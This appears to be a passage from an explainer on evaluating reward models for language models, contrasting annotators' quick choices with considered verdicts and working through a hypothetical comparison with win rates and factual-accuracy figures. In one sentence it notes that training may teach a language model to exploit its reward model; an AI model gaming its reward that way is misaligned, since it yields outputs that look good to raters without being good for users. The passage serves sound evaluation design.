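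A sounder test uses new answers that the language model wrote after training, since training may have taught it to exploit the reward model. One group of annotators makes quick choices between these answers and another gives considered verdicts. Neither group knows which reward model was used to train the language model that wrote each answer. The developer also checks something that doesn't depend on either group's judgment, such as whether the dates are right or the code runs.

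Suppose she trains one language model with a reward model based on quick choices and another with a reward model based on considered verdicts. The second language model wins 57% of the considered verdicts but only 46% of the quick choices, much as Bansal's results would suggest. On 400 factual questions with known answers, it gets 88% right and the first gets 81%, so she should use the second for factual questions. Those questions don't test which model writes better jokes, so she would have to find out which model's jokes people still enjoy after a few weeks.
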